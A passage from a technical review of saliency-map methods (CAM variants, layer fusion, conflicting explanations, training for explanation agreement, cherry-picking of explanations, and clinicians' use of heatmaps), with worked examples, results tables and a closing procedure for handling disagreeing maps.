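SVD-Fusion CAM combines only two layers, and weights each channel separately at each location. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues start from the gradient table described in the first section, with locations as rows and channels as columns. The singular value decomposition splits this table, G, into a sum of simple ones:

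G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term pairs one spatial pattern u with one combination of channels v, and σ gives its strength. The method keeps the r strongest terms and calls their sum Ĝ. It then uses Ĝ where HiResCAM uses the gradient:

L(p) = ReLU( Σₖ Ĝₖ(p) Aₖ(p) )

Keeping every term gives HiResCAM. With r = 1, all the channels share one spatial pattern, which brightens some locations and dims others.

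Proposition 1 in the paper compares these weights by how well they predict the effect of a small change ΔA in the feature maps. The score changes by approximately the sum of G × ΔA over all entries. A map built from another table of weights W predicts the sum of W × ΔA. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

size of the error ≤ ‖G − W‖ · ‖ΔA‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, a standard result, says that of all tables made of at most r such terms, Ĝ is the closest to G. It therefore gives the smallest bound. Grad-CAM's table is also a single term, because each column repeats one average, so its bound can't be lower than that of the best single term. The two are equal only if the strongest spatial pattern is flat, as it is at the last layer of a ResNet-50.

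The proposition is correct, but it supports less than one might think. HiResCAM uses G itself, so its bound is zero, and nothing in the proposition favours Ĝ over HiResCAM. The bound also describes the least favourable change, and on a particular change the better table can do worse. The first section's worked example, with two channels and four cells, shows this. The values are those before the ReLU:

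| Weights | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum | ‖G − W‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM (true contributions) | −4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| Strongest term only | −4.8 | 4.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 5.4 |

The strongest term retains 70% of the gradient table's sum of squares and correctly shows that the top left counts against the class. But it loses the bottom right, the most important cell. Setting both feature maps to zero would lower the score by 8. Grad-CAM predicts a drop of 9, while the strongest term predicts a rise of 1. The decomposition keeps large gradients, but a modest gradient can matter a lot where the activation is high.

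On real images, the strongest term retains 30% to 35% of the gradient table at the deepest layer and about 14% at the finer one. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe this as trading fidelity to the gradient for a more concentrated map, and accept that discarding so much can't count as removing noise. They justify the trade by localisation. On the deepest layer alone, the median lift on brain scans was 2.19, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM.

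Keeping a weight for each location also avoids a sign problem. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged, so software may return either version, and a method that uses v alone as channel weights can produce an inverted map. The sign was wrong on every brain scan and on 90.7% of the VOC photographs, and the uncorrected maps had a lift of 0.02 on the scans.

### When a second grid is worth adding

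Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use only the deepest layer at each resolution, because neighbouring layers often have the same resolution. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it and add up the weighted results. They advise adding a layer with a finer grid if the object fills fewer than about four cells of the deepest layer's grid. Four cells cover about 8% of the image on a 7 by 7 grid and 2% on a 14 by 14 grid.

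The estimate comes from the fact that the peak of an enlarged map always lies at the centre of a cell. A small object between two centres can't contain the peak, whatever the weights. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore require an object at least two cells wide and two cells high, or four cells in total. But cell centres are one cell apart, so an object one cell wide and one cell high already contains a centre. The extra factor of two is better seen as a safety margin, and they describe their argument as geometric rather than as a theorem.

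They tested the idea on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 VOC photographs. To see whether fusion helps methods in general, they applied the same rule to SVD-Grad-CAM, which uses a similar decomposition but reduces it to one weight per channel.

| Weights | Layers | Brain scans, pointing game | Brain scans, lift | VOC, pointing game | VOC, lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | Deepest | 20.5% | 1.63 | 90.0% | 1.54 |
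| One per channel | Two fused | 18.7% | 1.47 | 90.5% | 1.46 |
| One per location | Deepest | 25.8% | 2.19 | 91.2% | 1.72 |
| One per location | Two fused | 43.3% | 2.31 | 94.7% | 1.71 |

On the brain scans, fusion lowered pointing-game accuracy by 1.8 points with one weight per channel and raised it by 17.5 points with one weight per location. This is consistent with the problem with edge filters, since applying a single weight to a channel on a fine grid highlights everything its filter detected. It is also consistent with Wall and colleagues' poor result for averaged Grad-CAM maps on EfficientNet-B0, the network that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used for the photographs.

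The comparison used layers and fusion weights selected for the method with location weights, so the other method might have done better with layers and weights selected for it. The comparison also did not include a fused version of HiResCAM, which has a weight per location too, so it is unclear whether the decomposition contributes to the 17.5 points or whether any location weights would give the same result.

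Fusion helped with small objects more than large ones, roughly as predicted. On the photographs, it raised pointing-game accuracy by 21.4 points for objects that covered less than 5% of the image and by 1.0 point for those that covered more than 35%. Part of this trend is probably a ceiling effect, because the peak of almost any sensible map falls inside a very large object. Across individual images, the rank correlation between object size and gain was only −0.158.

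The evidence for four cells in particular is weaker. The estimate concerns the pointing game, but fusion improved the pointing game at every size. What changed sign, between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, was the effect on two other scores, energy and overlap. The number of cells doesn't explain the differences between tumours well either:

| Tumour | Cells on the 8 by 8 grid | Pointing game, deepest layer | Pointing game, fused |
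|---|---|---|---|
| Pituitary tumour | 0.90 | 7.3% | 27.7% |
| Glioma | 2.47 | 14.6% | 23.6% |
| Meningioma | 2.98 | 53.4% | 75.1% |

Meningiomas fill three times as many cells as pituitary tumours, yet gained slightly more points. The rule is still a useful rough guide because one can apply it before computing any map.

### Better localisation, but is the map more faithful?

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose the grids, the fusion weights and r by the average of three localisation scores on separate training images, so the 17.5 points don't come from choosing the settings that happened to score best on the evaluation images. But these scores favour maps that locate the tumour, even if the classifier relied on other parts of the image, as it may have done for gliomas.

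Insertion and deletion, measured on 180 images from each dataset, say more about faithfulness:

| Map | Brain scans, deletion (lower is better) | Brain scans, insertion (higher) | VOC, deletion (lower) | VOC, insertion (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, deepest layer | 0.4534 | 0.8446 | 0.3534 | 0.8378 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.5104 | 0.8471 | 0.3488 | 0.8477 |
| HiResCAM, deepest layer | 0.4417 | 0.8398 | 0.3412 | 0.8541 |

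Adding the second layer helped slightly on photographs. On the brain scans, the insertion score barely changed and the deletion score became clearly worse, rising from 0.4534 to 0.5104. HiResCAM, which uses one layer and no decomposition, beat the fused map on three of the four scores, though its lead on VOC insertion was not statistically significant.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues reply that the deletion result reflects the test more than the map. With a finely structured map, the test removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid patch. Replacing brain tissue also produces scans unlike anything in the training data, so they consider deletion least trustworthy where their method does badly. They recommend the single-layer version for anyone who relies on deletion.

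The first part of the reply is plausible, since when scattered pixels are removed, their neighbours still reveal much of what is missing. The second part would also count against insertion, which shows the model unnatural scans too, yet they cite insertion results in the method's favour. A fairer test would remove equal-sized blocks in order of each map's average heat, so that a fine map isn't penalised for its scattered pixels. If the fused map still lost, the extra detail would probably be wrong. Until someone runs such a test, the gain on brain scans is good evidence that the fused map finds tumours better, but no evidence that it describes the classifier better.

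### Vision transformers keep one grid

A standard vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and keeps the resulting 14 by 14 grid through every layer. An object that covers 5% of the image fills 9.8 cells in every layer, so combining layers can't sharpen the map. Only smaller patches or a larger image would do that, and both usually require retraining or adapting the model. Swin transformers are an exception because they merge neighbouring patches in deeper layers, so their grids shrink much as those of convolutional networks do.

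Another reason to combine a transformer's layers is that attention moves information between patches, so by the last layer a cell may hold evidence from elsewhere in the image. Attention rollout tracks this movement by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. In breast MRI tests by Poolpol and colleagues, a version of rollout that also uses gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM on the deletion metric.

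FullGrad also carries over. *TriggerNet* (2025), a system for detecting red palm mites on plants, applies it to a vision transformer as well as to convolutional networks, by adding bias contributions from all layers to the map for the input. An extended version, FullGrad+, which *LibraGrad* (2024) describes, also adds the product of input and gradient at every layer:

FullGrad+ = Σ over layers (layer's input × gradient) + Σ over biases (bias × gradient)

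In a ReLU network, each layer's products add up to the whole score apart from the later biases, so this sum counts much of the score once per layer. In transformers, the products alone don't add up this way because of other operations, such as softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret correct for this by treating whatever the gradient leaves out as a further bias. With or without that correction, the layers of a standard transformer all produce maps of the same decision on the same 14 by 14 grid, and the sum can be no sharper than any of them.

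## What should a user do when maps disagree?

Combining methods and layers gives a user more maps, which makes conflicts more likely. When two maps of the same prediction conflict, the user can keep the one they prefer, trust the regions where the maps overlap, fuse them, show both, or show neither.

Many people favour a particular method when explanations disagree. In the second study by Krishna and colleagues, participants choosing between two disagreeing explanations picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. Of the reasons they gave, 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data, which is no reason to believe a particular explanation. *Position* (2026), a call for firmer foundations in explainability research, includes a survey in which 44.1% of practitioners did not know how to check an explanation's quality and an equal share felt that explanations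 had helped them significantly.

Personal preference is no better a guide, because it can vary with the viewer's experience. In a study reported in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), students and research staff saw up to six unlabelled explanations of an animal photograph and picked at most two as the best. People who had used explanation methods before tended to prefer ProtoPNet, while those who hadn't tended to prefer ACE.

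Always using the same method has the advantage that users can't pick whichever map suits them, but that method may not show what they want to know. For example, Grad-CAM shows at best indirectly what happens when a region is missing.

### When is agreement evidence?

Trusting the overlap sounds safer. Suppose that each of three maps is right 80% of the time about whether a region matters, and that their errors are independent. When all three agree, the chance that they are right is

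0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%

If two of the three maps are copies of each other, their agreement counts as only two independent results, and the chance that they are right falls to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94.1%. If all three are copies, the chance is 80%, the same as for one map. Copies also make a majority vote less accurate. The vote is right 89.6% of the time with three independent maps, but only 80% of the time when two are copies, because the two copies always form the majority.

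CAM methods are far from independent, since at a given layer they all add up the same feature maps. The first section's worked example, with two channels and four cells, shows what can go wrong. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are near-copies there, and HiResCAM is the third map:

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
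| HiResCAM | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Median of the three | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the three | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Mean, counting the near-copies as one map | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.78 |
| True contribution to the score | −4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Two of the three maps rank the top left cell highest, so a majority vote selects it, although it lowered the score by four points. The median also ranks it first. The mean gives it nearly the same value as the two cells that supported the class. Counting the near-copies as one map ranks the cells correctly, but the fused map still gives the top left at least half the value of the other cells.

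Taimeskhanov found the same pattern on a trained network that could not use the lowest part of its input. The network was still a realistic classifier, with the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet images. Each test image stacked two pictures of the same kind of animal, with one in the strip that the network could not use. Seven of the eight CAM methods tested highlighted that strip. The strip's share of the map, measured by the root of the sum of squares, ranged from 19.9% for Score-CAM to 51.7% for Eigen-CAM, compared with about 49% for a uniform map. Only HiResCAM did not highlight the strip, so a majority vote among the eight methods would have wrongly identified it as important to the network.

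Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM made this error without using gradients, so mixing gradient-based and masking-based CAMs does not guarantee independent errors. HiResCAM was also imperfect, since its maps were dark over the lower 61% of the image while the unseen strip covered only 24%.

Showing the spread alongside the fused map helps users catch some of these errors. In the table, the standard deviation of the three maps is 0.47 at the top left, 0.13 at the top right and 0.22 at the bottom right, so a user could see from a map of the spread that the top left cell needs checking. The spread would not reveal an error that every component map shares, such as similar heat in the unseen strip.

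### A protocol for two conflicting maps

According to Sarpong and Commey, a user can learn from a disagreement between two methods only if the methods share a baseline, a path from the baseline to the image (where they use one), a way of perturbing the image, and a value function. The value function is the rule for what the model's output would be with some features absent. If any of these differ, they write, the disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model". *XALIGN* (2026), which proposes a visual tool for comparing explanations, is more optimistic and treats disagreement as an important source of insight into the model.

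The strict condition probably goes too far. For the classifier that recognises a dog by its face or its tail, removing the face doesn't lower the score, but the face alone is enough for the full score. The user needs both results to learn that the tail can substitute for the face. Such a disagreement is informative if the user knows what each method measures, but not if the user can't tell whether the maps differ because the methods answer different questions, because they use different baselines, or because of an error.

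Sarpong and Commey's four-step protocol is useful for finding that out. Here is how it applies to the worked example, where Grad-CAM gives the top left 1.00 and Score-CAM gives it 0.50.

1. **Check that both methods explain the same output, at the same level of detail.** Grad-CAM usually starts from the class score before softmax, while a Score-CAM implementation may use the probability. This can reverse the weights. Suppose that there are two classes, and that masking by one channel leaves scores of 4 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", while masking by another leaves 2 and −1. The first mask has the higher dog score, but its probability is only 0.50, against 0.95 for the second. The user should choose one output for both methods and draw both maps from the same layer.
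2. **Compare the value functions and baselines.** Grad-CAM measures the effect of tiny changes in the feature maps of the intact image. Score-CAM measures what the model does with part of the image when the rest is black. Replacing the black with a blur would show how much of the conflict comes from the baseline, but no setting turns one of these questions into the other.
3. **Measure each method's approximation error against a more expensive version.** Neither method here draws at random, so there is nothing to repeat. With Group-CAM, the user would compare the result with the full Score-CAM map.
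4. **Report a substantive disagreement only if everything matches in the first three steps.** Grad-CAM and Score-CAM don't get past step 2. The correct report is that they answer different questions.

This outcome leaves the top-left cell in doubt, but the user can test it directly. Setting both feature maps to zero in that cell raises the class score from 8 to 12, excluding the constant, so the cell counts against the class and both maps are misleading about it. On a real image, the user can cover the disputed region and run the model again, preferably with two or three different fillings, each of which requires one forward pass. Covering the strip in Taimeskhanov's network would leave the output unchanged and expose the error that seven methods shared. The usual concern about unnatural images still applies, but unlike a vote among maps, the test answers a question the user has chosen.

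The protocol follows from the definitions of the methods. Sarpong and Commey did not test whether people who use it draw better conclusions.

### Training the model so that its explanations agree

One can also change the model instead of the explanations. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a term to the training loss that rewards agreement between two explanation methods:

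loss = (1 − λ) × (prediction loss) − λ × [ μ × (rank correlation) + (1 − μ) × (ordinary correlation) ]

Both correlations compare the two methods' attributions for the same case. The setting λ controls how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations. The printed formula adds the correlations to the loss instead of subtracting them. Since training minimises the loss, this would reward disagreement, so the plus sign is presumably a mistake.

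They used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as the pair and trained small networks on three tables of data with six or seven features each. On the California Housing data, the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss did not include. These are the accuracies in percent, with μ at 0.75 wherever the agreement term was active:

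| Dataset | Linear model | Network, λ = 0 | Network, λ = 0.5 | Network, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Training for agreement at λ = 0.5 lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points, but the drop depends on the settings. With only the ordinary correlation in the loss (μ = 0), accuracy on California Housing fell to 80.3%, below the linear model, which needs no explanation method.

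Methods can agree without being faithful. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for one form of this problem. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones with no predictive value, then counted how often an explanation's top five features included at least one of them. A random ranking would do so more than 98% of the time. On the Electricity data, the figure for LIME fell from 11.8% with ordinary training to 9.1% with λ = 0.5. On Bank Marketing, the figure for SmoothGrad fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. The researchers conclude that training for agreement does not corrupt the explanations.

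On California Housing, however, junk features appeared more often for five of the six methods. Four of the increases were under two percentage points, but SHAP's figure rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. The test is also easy to pass, because it detects explanations that credit useless features but not ones that rank the useful features in the wrong order.

A more basic difficulty is that the trained model is a different model from the original. When both patches are fully visible, the two-patch classifier min(1, A + B) gives each patch a gradient of 0 and an Integrated Gradients value of 0.5. For the linear model 0.5(A + B), both methods give 0.5, as do removal, showing one patch alone and the Shapley value. These explanations are correct, but they agree because the linear model can't use one piece of evidence in place of another, so a dog whose tail is out of the frame gets a score of 0.5 instead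 of 1.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their networks became closer to linear as λ rose. Linearity can't fully explain the higher agreement, because increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made the networks similarly linear but barely raised agreement. Training for agreement doesn't help a user decide which of two maps of an existing classifier is right, and the experiments didn't include images or CAMs.

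### Whoever picks the map can pick the convenient one

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) distinguish the cooperative situation assumed so far, in which the user wants the truth, such as a team debugging its own model, from an adversarial one, in which the person providing the explanation has something to lose. A bank may want to hide discrimination, or a medical device maker may want to hide a flaw. The provider can do this without changing the model or inventing anything, by switching to another explanation method, changing the settings, or rerunning a method that uses random draws until it gives a convenient result. For one rejected loan application, Goethals and colleagues found that they could get any feature into the explanation just by switching algorithms.

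Heatmaps give at least as much freedom to pick a convenient explanation. Seven CAM methods, four layers and three ways of scaling the colours give 84 maps of one prediction, though many may be near-duplicates. A supplier whose classifier relies on a metal token in an X-ray could look for a map that highlights the lungs instead. Someone who can also choose the model has even more options. *X Hacking* (2024) describes searching among equally accurate models for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance, and notes that automated model selection makes this easy to do by accident.

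Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied explanations that state what would have to change for the model to decide differently. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher on the criterion the provider set for choosing among them.

The weakness is that a provider can choose the criterion after seeing the results. In one invented example, a woman with a temporary job applies for a loan. If the best explanation is the one that changes the fewest features, the winner changes her income and gender. If it is the one with the smallest distance after rescaling, the winner changes her income, job and age, but not her gender. Its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the other explanation. The difference is small, but either criterion gives the provider a respectable reason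 for choosing the explanation it wanted. A provider can do the same with heatmaps by choosing between faithfulness scores, since deletion and insertion can rank different maps first, as they did for the dog with a collar.

Hinns and colleagues then simulated an audit on census data. The provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status, but said that it chose those with the fewest changes. The auditor would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, and eight of the first 100 revealed the deception. Average scores helped even less, since the restricted explanations needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones in 25 of 100 comparisons. This can happen because the search stops at the first explanation that works, and restricting it can keep it from making changes that have no effect.

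The same reasoning applies to heatmaps, although these experiments did not involve them. Goethals and colleagues want providers to disclose their method and settings and, in the longer run, want agreed standards and independent auditors. Hinns and colleagues point out that disclosure alone is not enough. An auditor who reproduces a map knows that the stated procedure can produce it, but not how many other maps the provider drew and discarded. Committing to a procedure before anyone sees a map does more to address this problem than checking afterwards.

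### How doctors act on heatmaps

Whether to show several maps, or any, also depends on what people do with them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that clinicians generally rate heatmaps favourably. In one of the more rigorous studies it covered, which measured decisions, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. When the explanations led surgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

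*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists read 912 images first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image by the time they used Grad-CAM, so familiarity could explain much of the improvement and probably most of the time saved.

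Explanations can also persuade people to accept a model's wrong answer. Six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with the help of *Proto-Caps*, a model whose explanations rate features of the nodule and show typical examples. The explanations made the radiologists more likely to diagnose correctly when the model was right, but also more likely to make a wrong diagnosis when it was wrong. The explanations weren't heatmaps, but a fused map that looks cleaner than its components could plausibly have the same effect.

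None of these results comes from showing doctors conflicting or fused maps. The closest evidence, from *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, is discouraging for side-by-side displays. Clinical users saw both saliency maps and scores for the relevance of whole facial regions. Their usefulness ratings for the two were strongly correlated, and they used the terms for them interchangeably. If users don't notice that two displays show different things, they are unlikely to work out why the displays conflict. A short label under each map, such as "effect of hiding this region", might help, although that is a guess.

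### A procedure

The steps below rest partly on evidence and partly on judgement.

1. **State the question before drawing any map.** "How far does the score for 'dog' fall if this region is blurred?" is specific enough, while "what matters?" is not. The need for this step is well established, since exact methods give different answers to different questions. Which question to ask is a judgement about what the explanation is for.

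2. **Discard maps that fail the weight randomisation test.** This step has solid experimental support, but how much a map must change to pass is a judgement.

3. **Fix the method, the faithfulness score and their settings in advance, and write them down.** Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist is a good template. It covers the model and the output explained, the features and how the map displays them, the baseline, the value function or perturbations, the path or sampling, the method's mathematical guarantees, the computing budget and random seeds, a randomisation test, scores for faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. That choosing afterwards inflates scores is a matter of statistics, and the simulated audits show how hard it is to detect. That a checklist changes how people behave is so far only a reasonable hope.

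4. **Check the choice on images and perturbations that played no part in it.** Compare a fused map with its best component and with the equal average, and use at least one score that didn't set the fusion weights. The statistical case for fresh data is strong. How many images to use, and how large a gain justifies the extra computation, depends on the application.

5. **Find out why the remaining maps disagree, and test the disputed region directly.** Count near-copies as one map. Fuse maps only if they answer the same question, and otherwise keep them apart with labels. The algebra of averaging supports this advice, but nobody has shown in the studies above that it leads to better decisions.

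6. **Report the disagreement that remains, or withhold the map.** If two maps still conflict on a region that would change what the user does, show both and mark the region as unresolved. If no map has passed the earlier steps, give the prediction without one. This is a judgement, but the neurosurgeons' results suggest that leaving out a heatmap may cost little accuracy.
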